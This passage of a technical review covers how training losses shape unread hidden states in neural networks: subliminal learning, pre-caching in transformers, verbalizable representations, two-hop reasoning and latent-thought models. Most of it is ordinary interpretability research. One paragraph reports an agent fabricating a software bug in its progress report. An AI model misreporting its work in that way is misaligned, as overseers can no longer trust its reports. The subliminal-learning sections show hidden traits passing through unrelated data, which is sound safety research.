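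*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) comes closer to the comparison of the two skulls. Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Here the teacher was an "oracle" without the skill that the experimenters wanted to remove, such as part of arithmetic. One student started as a trained model and the other from random weights, and both learned to match the oracle's next-token probabilities. The experimenters then retrained each student on the skill for 500 steps. Distillation into a fresh network makes unlearning harder to reverse, because a pretrained student can match the oracle's outputs and still keep some of what it used to perform the skill, while a fresh student has no earlier skill for retraining to uncover.

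### A skill that travels through unrelated outputs

This suggests that output training controls internal variables only weakly. The best evidence that its effects still extend far beyond the outputs in the loss is "subliminal learning", which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. In their simplest experiment, a network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has two hidden layers of 256 units, ten outputs for the digits, and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning.

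The teacher's training loss uses only its ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to match only the teacher's three auxiliary outputs, on images of random noise. Yet when Cloud and colleagues tested the student's digit outputs on real digits, it was right more than 50% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and found an average accuracy of 55.3%, with individual students scoring between 26% and 76%.

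The student's loss compares probabilities over three outputs. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change these probabilities, so at each step the loss is directly sensitive to at most two of the 256 directions in the last hidden layer. The loss has no term for the digit outputs.

**The theorem.** Cloud and colleagues proved that if student and teacher share a starting point, a small enough gradient step towards any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. The first-order argument is short. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the weights at the shared start. The teacher's auxiliary outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the student's first step is

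$$\delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore has a component towards the teacher unless the teacher's training left the auxiliary outputs unchanged on these inputs. If the teacher took one small gradient step, $\Delta$ points along the negative gradient of the teacher's loss. The student's step then lowers that loss too, even though the student never computes it.

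Suppose a network has two weights, and training changed the teacher's weights by $(0.3, 0.4)$. If the auxiliary output has derivatives $(1, -1)$ with respect to the weights, the teacher's auxiliary output changed by $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, and the student's weights move in the direction $(-0.1, 0.1)$. The dot product with $(0.3, 0.4)$ is 0.01, so the student moves slightly towards the teacher overall, although its first weight moves away from the teacher's. If the derivatives are $(4, -3)$, the teacher's auxiliary output didn't change and the student doesn't move.

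The argument requires the teacher and student to share a start, so that the gap between their outputs reflects what the teacher learned. Without a shared start, the gap mostly reflects the difference between two random starts. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using a smaller network with 20 auxiliary outputs. The student reached 75.2% with a shared start and 9.5% without one.

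Li and colleagues also found that the skill passed through the hidden weights that both sets of outputs use. With the hidden layer frozen, accuracy stayed at 8.4%, the same as with no training. With the output weights frozen and only the hidden layer training, it was 73.1%. More auxiliary outputs exposed more of the skill, with accuracy rising sharply between one and ten outputs and then levelling off. This fits a result in a forum post, *zroe1's shortform*, where the number of directions that stood out in the student's last hidden layer was roughly the number of auxiliary outputs.

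The theorem covers a single small step, but training the student takes about 300. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the gradient of the student's own loss with that of the digit loss, which the student never uses, throughout training. The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, so on average they were nearly perpendicular.

Whenever the student's gradient would also have lowered the digit loss, Kitkana and Arora then subtracted the component that would have done so. Digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing, but the loss curve for the auxiliary outputs looked the same as before. This is strong evidence that the slight alignment causes the transfer. It also means that a student can match the auxiliary outputs equally well whether or not it can classify digits.

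A milder intervention had little effect. Kitkana and Arora penalized changes in the auxiliary outputs from their starting values, with the penalty at full strength for the first of five passes over the data and fading to zero by the end. Average accuracy was still 49.0%. The penalty depends on the same three outputs as the loss, so it can slow the side effect but cannot target it specifically.

In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) use the same digits to show that the two networks' starting weights need not closely match for transfer to occur. They argue that transfer depends on whether the output layers are compatible. Li and colleagues' failed student started from entirely different weights, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the output layer from that of the other layers. Cloud and colleagues' theorem is consistent with both results because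 it gives a condition under which transfer should occur and doesn't prove that transfer is impossible without that condition.

### The same effect in language models

In the language-model version, a teacher instructed to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a student is fine-tuned on the results. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "cat" 91.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% before fine-tuning and 2.9% for a student fine-tuned on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

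*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This now looks wrong as a general claim. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, obtained the effect with LoRA adapters of every size and with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also obtained it in a small model by training all the weights with plain SGD.

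Tang and colleagues also tested the shared start. They counted the students that came to favour the target animal more than every control student did, and measured by how much.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same start but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
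| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Gains are in percentage points of probability. Transfer without a shared start is statistically clear but usually much weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to also damage the student's general ability to model text.

Training a student on some tokens can change its probability for others through the readout, even if the teacher and student don't start from the same weights. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) gave a teacher a strong preference for one token, such as "seven", and removed that token from the student's loss. The student's probability for the token still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. The rows for "seven" and "eight" in the output matrix point in similar directions, so when the student adjusts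 its hidden state to match the teacher on "eight", the score for "seven" also rises. When Madl made the removed token's row perpendicular to those of its closest neighbours, the probability fell below 0.001. Making the row perpendicular to randomly chosen directions instead had no effect.

Training can therefore change an output that the loss omits, because that output's readout row overlaps with the rows of outputs the loss includes. Different pretrained models learn similar relations between words, which would explain why the effect persists when the starting weights change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which the student learns to add roughly one fixed vector to its hidden states. That account doesn't extend to the digit classifier, where a student that could train only its additive terms stayed near 10% accuracy.

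Tang and colleagues also provide a language-model parallel to the two skulls. They taught teachers the preference through synthetic documents, with the relevant sentences at the start of each document for some teachers and at the end for others. Both kinds of teacher favoured the animal about equally when asked, but those trained with the sentences at the start passed on much less of the preference. Unlike the skulls, these teachers differ in some of their outputs, and the students learned from their full next-token probabilities. But testing only the teachers' preference would not have revealed the difference in how much they passed on.

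### Influence without control

In the digit classifier, the student's loss has no term for the digit outputs, yet training moves them in a consistent direction and they end up useful. Training even pushes them towards particular values, which control requires. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that unread variables simply drift.

But the student's loss doesn't determine which labelling the digit outputs are pushed toward. When Madl trained a teacher on scrambled digit labels, the student learned the scrambled labelling. A student whose initial weights differed from its teacher's learned neither the scrambled labelling nor the correct one. The push also fades as the student's auxiliary outputs come to match the teacher's, whatever the student's accuracy by then. That may be why students with the same settings finished with accuracies from 26% to 76%. Kitkana and Arora's intervention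 kept accuracy at chance without visibly worsening the loss. The auxiliary loss strongly influences the digit outputs, but it controls them only in the sense that it tends to make them copy whatever the teacher learned.

In the skull network, the loss controls the picture and influences every neuron that helps produce it. The loss doesn't favour one way of producing the skull over another, so the starting weights and the path of training determine which one the network learns. Fine-tuning controls behaviour on its training examples, but old capabilities may survive and unrelated features may change.

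The huge hidden states in Sharma and Vu's looped models fit the same pattern. They are a by-product of training weights that also served the predictions, much as the student's digit skill is a by-product of learning the auxiliary outputs. Only the digit skill was useful, but neither loss had a term that distinguished useful by-products from useless ones. Structure in an unread hidden state, even useful structure, is therefore not evidence that the training loss will preserve it.

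## Hidden computation in ordinary next-token models

Most language models are standard transformers, which have no loop and never take a hidden state as input. Their pretraining applies next-token loss at every position. If training controlled only what the readout exposes at each position, a token's hidden state should contain whatever helps predict the next token, plus by-products that training does not constrain.

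Standard transformers do not behave this way, because of attention. At every layer except the last, a token's hidden state contributes to the prediction at its own position, and later tokens can also use it through attention. A feature that does nothing for the next token can therefore change a prediction fifty tokens later, and the loss on that later prediction can train the feature.

### How a later loss reaches an earlier hidden state

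Take a text of three tokens, with hidden states $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ and next-token losses $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. Attention looks only at earlier positions, so $h_2$ may depend on $h_1$ but not the reverse. Treat the third prediction as a function of $h_1$, $h_2$ and the third token. A change in $h_1$ can then reach $L_3$ in two ways, either directly or by first changing $h_2$:

$$\frac{dL_3}{dh_1} = \frac{\partial L_3}{\partial h_1} + \left(\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L_3}{\partial h_2}$$

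Suppose $h_1$ contains a number $b$ that has no effect on the first two predictions. Position 2 attends to position 1 and stores $0.4b$ in its hidden state. Position 3 adds half of $b$ and half of the stored value to the score of the correct next token. Raising $b$ by 1 then raises that score by $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. If $L_3$ falls by 0.2 for each unit of score, the derivative of the total loss with respect to $b$ is $-0.14$, of which $-0.10$ comes directly from position 1 and $-0.04$ comes through position 2. The first two losses contribute nothing to this derivative, but gradient descent still adjusts the weights that produced $b$ at position 1.

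Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, arrange these gradients in a triangle. They imagine that each position has its own copy of the weights, and make one entry for each pairing of a position's weights with the loss at that position or a later one. Three tokens give six entries. Three link a position to its own loss, and the others link position 1 to $L_2$ and $L_3$, and position 2 to $L_3$. For 64 tokens, 64 entries link a position to its own loss and 2,016 link it to a later one, although many of these may be tiny. In a real transformer all positions share their weights, so the update is the sum of all the entries.

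Scale is an exception because attention in a pre-norm transformer works on normalised copies of the hidden states, so making $h_1$ longer does not change what positions 2 and 3 receive from it at that layer. Later losses can affect the length of $h_1$ only by the same weak route as in a looped model.

### Preparing for later tokens

Researchers had already found that a hidden state often contains information about tokens beyond the next one. Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

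To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models, which can attend to earlier hidden states as usual. Training blocks the gradient from each loss to those states, leaving only the entries of the triangle that link a position to its own loss. This should remove any pre-caching but leave breadcrumbs.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards computing values in advance. Position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$, the model must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it must output $x_n$. The efficient solution is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, where it doesn't help with the current output, and add up the stored values later. With $p = 0.01$, about 90% of these sines never enter any target. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to compute them anyway, and its error (divided by $p$) was 0.096. The myopic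 model's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

On ordinary English, preparation mattered much less. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens reached 5.33, so the myopic model obtained about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model only for its current prediction while letting it attend to the ordinary model's hidden states. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later predictions raises the ordinary model's loss on current ones by only about 0.02 nats. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, but found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

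Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added an explanation they call circuit sharing, which the 2024 study had left out. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps predict the next token at position 40, training will build the weights that compute it, and those weights may also compute it at position 10, where it has no immediate use.

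For any hidden state, their method splits the gradient exactly into three parts. The direct part passes through that state to the loss at its own position, the pre-cached part passes through it to later losses, and the shared part doesn't pass through it at all. To find out which part built a feature, they trained a small model and recorded the feature's direction. They then repeated the training with the same random seed and data order, and added up how far each part of each update moved the feature towards its final value.

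Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on simple children's stories, where myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. This increase of 0.76 is far larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2, but the two studies blocked gradients at different points. Attention reads an earlier state through two vectors computed from it, a key and a value. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that compute these vectors, but not the earlier state itself. Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient at the vectors, so later losses could not train those weights either. This also removes much of the signal for learning what attention should fetch from earlier tokens, so some of the larger increase may have little to do with preparing hidden states. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones did, so simple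 syntax did not require preparation.

Information about future tokens is also weak evidence of preparation. Rofin and colleagues removed features one at a time from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. They separately trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead from a single hidden state. The features most useful to this map tended to be those with relatively more effect on the next prediction. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for look-ahead of a few tokens, though it doesn't rule out preparation for other purposes.

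How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the hidden states of models trained on text from a formal grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens. When the task was to find a path, the hidden states held much more information about tokens further ahead.

### Beliefs and plans

Predicting a sequence well can require a model to keep track of more than the next token's probabilities. Consider a source that repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. A reader who joins partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the source is, but can keep a probability for each of the three phases. Write these probabilities as a row vector $\eta$. After a token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

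$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each phase to each other phase, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Starting from equal probabilities, two short texts lead to quite different beliefs.

| Text so far | Belief about the next phase | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, the token after that |
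|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Certainly the random bit | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | Equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 | 50% | 1 |

Both beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction, so the loss at the current position does not reward the model for distinguishing them. After one more token, they can lead to opposite predictions.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers preserve such distinctions. One source emitted two random bits followed by a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 otherwise. An ideal observer of this source passes through 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the source's output, then used linear regression to recover the correct belief from the hidden states. Distances between the recovered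 beliefs closely matched those between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched differences between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$).

The regression needed the hidden states of all layers together to recover the beliefs and failed with the last layer alone. Sharma and Vu's argument would roughly suggest this, because the last layer's output goes only to the readout, where any distinction that doesn't affect the next token is useless. Other positions can still use such a distinction at earlier layers.

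A transformer doesn't have to store the belief, however, because it can still attend to the original tokens and could recompute the belief at the next position. Shai and colleagues' result therefore shows that training built this information into the hidden states, but not whether later losses trained the model to store it at those positions or whether it spread there through shared weights.

Rofin and colleagues could separate these possibilities in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes could recover both these squares and the others from the hidden states, but were less accurate for the others, especially in deeper layers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the gradient contributed to representing those other squares.

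| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't matter yet, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero. Later losses contribute through those hidden states, but shared weights contribute more. Much of what the model represents about these squares seems to be there because the same computation is useful at other positions.

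Large models also plan particular words in advance. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, its hidden states contained features for the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to end the line with "habit" instead.

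More recent work from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), finds that such a plan also affects the words before the rhyme. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a first line ending in "night", and the model planned to end the second with "fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the hidden states, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". A planned word is therefore only partly hidden from the losses on the words before it, since it helps to predict them. These models were also trained further after pretraining, so we can't attribute their plans to next-token loss alone.

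### Directions the output matrix barely reads

A hidden state can also carry information in directions where changes have almost no direct effect on the scores the output matrix produces. Two studies from 2024 found that language models use these directions for quite different purposes.

Cancedda, in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), divided the directions of the hidden state into bands according to how strongly the matrices that translate to and from the vocabulary respond to them. The weakest band carries the signals behind "attention sinks". An attention head's weights over tokens must sum to 1, so when no token has useful information for the head, the weight still has to go somewhere, often to the first token in the text. Cancedda could remove large parts of the other bands and keep the loss low, as long as the attention sinks still worked. The output matrix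 barely responds to these signals, but they affect later predictions, and the losses on those predictions, through attention.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied neurons that affect the current prediction without using attention and with little direct effect on the scores. Their effect depends on the normalisation before the output matrix.

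Suppose the hidden state is $(3, 4, 0)$. The output matrix ignores the third entry and multiplies the first two normalised entries by 4 to give the scores of two words. RMSNorm divides the state by about 2.89, so the scores are 4.16 and 5.54, and the second word gets a probability of 80%. Now a neuron changes the third entry to 8.66. The root-mean-square doubles to 5.77, which halves both scores and lowers the second word's probability to 67%. The loss rises from 0.22 to 0.41 if the second word occurs, and falls from 1.61 to 1.10 if the first does.

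The third entry affects the loss even though the output matrix maps it to zero. This is compatible with the lemma that a normalised readout hides overall scale, because enlarging only the third entry makes the other two smaller after normalisation. Next-token loss can therefore train neurons that write to such entries to lower the model's confidence when it is often wrong. To find what a loss leaves uncontrolled, we have to examine the entire readout, including the normaliser, and everything else that uses the state.

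### Which representations can be put into words

Gurnee and colleagues developed a tool, the Jacobian lens, that takes both present and future readouts into account. It measures how a small change in the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the last layer's state at the same position and at later ones. The lens averages this derivative over positions and over a thousand prompts:

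$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call representations along these directions verbalizable. In the middle layers, about 25 are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden state.

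This small part plays a large role in reasoning that the model doesn't write down. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the spider without naming it. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues took 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step and split the model's representation of that step into a verbalizable part, which accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the verbalizable part for that of a different step produced the answer for the new step in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they also prevented that swap from changing the verbalizable part. This is good evidence that verbalizable representations carry the intermediate step in questions like these.

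Training also has some control over the other 90% of the hidden state. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with a fixed line width, it must track the number of characters to know where to break the line. It broke lines in the right places although no number appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers didn't move the breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So the model uses some information to predict the next token without putting it in verbalizable form, and next-token loss depends on that information.

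Similarly, because the lens averages over contexts, it misses a direction that raises a token's score in half of them and lowers it equally in the other half, even though the loss depends on that direction in every context. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to name. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens an incomplete picture of what a model can verbalize.

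They also used this connection between speech and unwritten reasoning to train a model. They took tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly finished, added a question asking the model to reflect, and supplied an answer based on ethical principles. The loss covered only this answer. The model's behaviour changed in tests even though nobody asked it to reflect. On tasks where an AI agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report its progress, the dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Hidden states in the middle layers contained more ethics-related concepts before the model began its report. Suppressing 176 directions for such concepts raised the score back to 0.22, but did not affect the original model. On a second honesty test, suppression undid only part of the improvement.

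Training on later text therefore changed how the model processed earlier text, and the changed hidden states affected its behaviour. The gradient from the reflection may have reached those states through attention. Training on the reflection could also have changed the states by updating the shared weights, much as training gave the student in subliminal learning a skill that its loss never covered. Repeating the experiment while blocking the gradient from the reflection to earlier states would distinguish these explanations.

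### Questions that take two steps

If losses can shape hidden states this well, it is surprising how badly language models can do on some short chains of reasoning. Suppose a model has learned that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol. To name the wife of Alice's son without writing out its reasoning, the model must first find Bob, the "bridge", and then use Bob to find Carol.

In *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have already memorised the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other had been learned in pretraining. This shows that the models can do some two-step reasoning internally, but that learning two facts separately doesn't ensure that a model can use them together.

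A common explanation is that a standard transformer may store a fact in too early a layer to combine it with another. The model has to identify Bob in an early layer so that a later layer can look up his wife. If the fact about Bob's wife only ever appeared alone in training, the model may have stored it in an early layer, which is enough to answer a direct question but too early for the second step. Pretraining text presumably uses familiar facts in more varied ways, which might explain why those facts are easier to combine.

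Looping should solve this problem, because every loop has access to the same weights. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoLoop* with two invented worlds of 500 entities each. Training included all 10,000 facts from both worlds, but two-step questions from only the first. The looped model ran its layers twice, and the loss applied only to the output of the second loop. The comparison model was a standard transformer with two copies of the same layers, each with its own weights.

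| Model | New questions about the first world | Questions about the second world |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Below 20% | About 0% |
| Looped transformer | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| Looped transformer with a corrected bridge | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

The looped model did much better than the standard one, but still failed on most questions about the second world. The first step succeeded in both worlds. When Fu and colleagues applied the readout after the first loop, the correct bridge had a probability of essentially 1. But the hidden state pointed in quite a different direction from the bridge's token embedding, which is how entities normally enter the model. Their cosine similarity was only 0.33 for the first world and 0.27 for the second.

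The last row of the table shows the result of replacing half of this hidden state with the normalised embedding of the most probable token. The correction applies at one position, between the two loops, and involves no further training. It worked, which means that the second loop could retrieve the second fact. Something in the original hidden state had kept the second loop from using the bridge, even though the readout could identify it.

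This result illustrates the problem Sharma and Vu describe, and it involves more than scale. During training, entities from the second world never served as bridges, so no loss depended on whether their hidden states would work as input to a second step. Entities from the first world did serve as bridges, and the model answered far more questions about them. The difference in similarity between the worlds seems too small to explain the whole gap in accuracy. Training may instead have fitted the second loop to the hidden states that first-world bridges produced, so it worked with them even though they were poorly aligned. The second-world facts had also never served as the second step of a question, but this can't be the main obstacle, since correcting the bridge was enough to overcome it.

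Current models may still be able to reason internally despite their difficulty with invented facts. Sonnet 4.5 answered almost all of Gurnee and colleagues' two-step questions about familiar facts, although shortcuts are harder to rule out for these questions than for ones about invented facts. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$ without writing any steps, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's rankings at successively later layers.

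### Unread now and never read

Sharma and Vu's blind spots do not affect any of the losses applied. A looser version of their claim, that training controls only what a token's own readout exposes, is clearly wrong for standard transformers. In Wu and colleagues' task, the sines had no effect on the prediction at the position where the model computed them, but losses at later positions trained the model to compute them accurately.

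The stricter version fits the evidence better. It correctly predicts that a distinction can disappear at the last layer when the readout does not need it. It also fits the failures in the second invented world, where training used the hidden states to name an entity but never to take a further step.

Whether a variable is read in this sense depends on the training data as well as the architecture. Attention could carry almost any feature to a later position, but a gradient arises only if some training text makes a later prediction depend on that feature. Even rare use can be enough. In Wu and colleagues' task, the error divided by $p$ was 0.003 when 30% of targets used the sines, 0.016 when 10% did and 0.096 when 1% did. If no targets used the sines, the loss would not depend on them. This resembles the control problem in which any positive penalty on $x_2$ changed the optimal policy. But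 a training run is finite, so a use that is rare enough may have no practical effect.

A model's behaviour on its training data may not show which hidden variables training has failed to shape. The looped model in Fu and colleagues' experiment answered every training question correctly, and its poor bridge representations showed only when a question required the model to use them in a new way. Latent-thought models trained only on the answer face the same risk.

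## Latent thoughts trained only through the answer

The latent thoughts in Coconut and CODI have no loss of their own, but the loss on the answer can reach every part of them. The concern is therefore that many different thoughts lead to the same answer, and that the answer need not depend on the thoughts at all. In looped models, the concern was instead that changes in scale did not affect the loss.

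The second possibility arises because the model can still attend to the question. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the model's output as $p(y \mid x, e_{1:K})$, where $y$ is the answer, $x$ the question and $e_{1:K}$ the $K$ latent thoughts. A loss on $y$ rewards a correct answer regardless of how much the model relied on $x$ and how much on $e_{1:K}$.

### Many thoughts, one answer

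Suppose a question asks for $3 \times 4 + 5$, and the model has one latent thought before it answers 17. The thought could hold 12, the result of the first step, or −12, if later layers subtract the thought instead of adding it. It could hold anything if the model works out 12 from the question while it produces the answer. The loss is the same in all three cases.

A toy model shows how training might settle on one of these. For a question of the form $ab + c$, let the thought be $z = \gamma ab$ and the answer be

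$$\hat{y} = \alpha z + \beta ab + c$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much the answer depends on the thought, and $\beta$ sets how much of the product comes straight from the question. Every answer is right if $\alpha\gamma + \beta = 1$. With the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$, the gradient on the thought is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \alpha(\hat{y} - y)$$

This gradient is zero when the answer is right, whether the thought holds 12, −12 or something useless. If $\alpha = 0$, the gradient is zero even when the answer is wrong.

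If training starts with $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, the gradient on $\beta$ is at first ten times as large as the gradient on $\alpha$ or $\gamma$, because the effect of $\alpha$ is multiplied by $\gamma$ and vice versa. Gradient descent in small steps ends with $\beta \approx 0.94$, so the thought supplies only about 6% of the product. The direct route supplies the rest because it learns faster at the start, although a model that relied entirely on the thought would have the same loss.

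A real transformer has a limited number of layers to work out an answer from the question, so the direct route should become harder as a problem requires more dependent steps. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shortcut in a system where a pretrained model receives latent messages from a second network. They hypothesize that, because the messages are noise early in training and the pretrained model is already competent, the easiest way to lower the loss may be to ignore the messages.

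### Removing the thoughts

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that researchers widely treat latent thoughts as a scratchpad the model consults. If a model uses them this way, removing them should change its answers.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, each with six latent thoughts. They used GSM8k-Aug, a set of school maths problems, and two sets of logic problems, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A logic problem lists statements such as "Every sterpus is a zumpus" and asks which category something belongs to. To remove thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end-of-latent-mode marker early, then compared the model's answer with the one it gave after all six thoughts.

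On the logic problems, the latent models rarely needed any of their thoughts to reach the same answer. Models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their written reasoning. On GSM8k-Aug, every latent model needed some of its thoughts, but a smaller share than the text models needed of their written steps.

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut solves these logic problems by using its thoughts to search several paths at once. The removal test shows that the model doesn't need to search in its thoughts to reach the answer. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out, the test doesn't rule out a search while the model processes the question.

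The form of the answer also seems to affect how much a model uses its thoughts. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, trained Coconut on two versions of the same GSM8K maths problems, one asking for a number and the other offering two options. At several points in training, they replaced all the thoughts with random noise of the same length, or with thoughts from another question, and counted how many answers changed.

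| Version | Replacement | Answers changed, early in training | Answers changed, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Noise | 64.1% | 87.4% |
| Open-ended | Another question's thoughts | 88.7% | 93.2% |
| Two options | Noise | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Two options | Another question's thoughts | 33.3% | 11.3% |

An open-ended answer can change in many more ways than a choice between two letters, so the levels are not directly comparable. The opposite trends are harder to explain by this difference. Offering two options may let a model answer without working out the number, although the two models also started from different written-reasoning models. Coconut beat written reasoning on the two-option version, where the thoughts mattered less, by 86.8% to 82.8%, and lost on the open-ended one, by 35.6% to 44.6%.

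### Separating the thoughts from the training

Written reasoning in training may explain why latent models beat models trained to answer directly on logic problems, even though they seem to depend little on their latent thoughts there. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments with GPT-2, Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA and a direct-answer model scored 76.0%, but only Coconut's training included written reasoning.

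To separate these effects, they trained a single model to answer directly, reason in text first, or produce latent thoughts first. All three modes used the same weights and training data, so any difference in accuracy had to come from what the model did before answering. The earlier advantage probably came from the training, because on both logic datasets Coconut's latent mode did no better than its direct mode, and CODI's two modes were within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

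Latent thoughts helped more on maths. A CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B and trained in the same three modes scored 36.7% on GSM8k when answering directly, 41.6% with latent thoughts and 42.1% with written reasoning. On MultiArith, another arithmetic test, latent thoughts raised its accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3%. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, they made no clear difference.

The 4.9-point gain on GSM8k is much smaller than the gains measured against a separately trained direct-answer model. For example, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CODI model scored 56.0% on GSM8k-Aug, while their direct-answer model scored 30.1%. The experiments also differ in training data and settings, so the choice of baseline may explain only part of the difference between the gains.

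A gain over direct answers could also come from having more positions to compute with, regardless of which vectors the model feeds into them. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by giving a single model extra input vectors, learned in training and identical for every question. The model could still attend to the question at these positions, but it did not feed each result into the next position as Coconut does. With 12 such vectors, GPT-2 scored 97.7% on ProsQA, where Coconut scored 97.0%, and 26.5% on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 34.1%.

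For ProsQA, then, a model does not need latent thoughts that vary with the question. The gap on GSM8K could mean that their content helps there, but the two models were also trained differently. Adding more latent vectors did not reliably improve accuracy on GSM8K, either in Coconut or in the systems that Coda-Forno and colleagues built.

### Reading the thoughts

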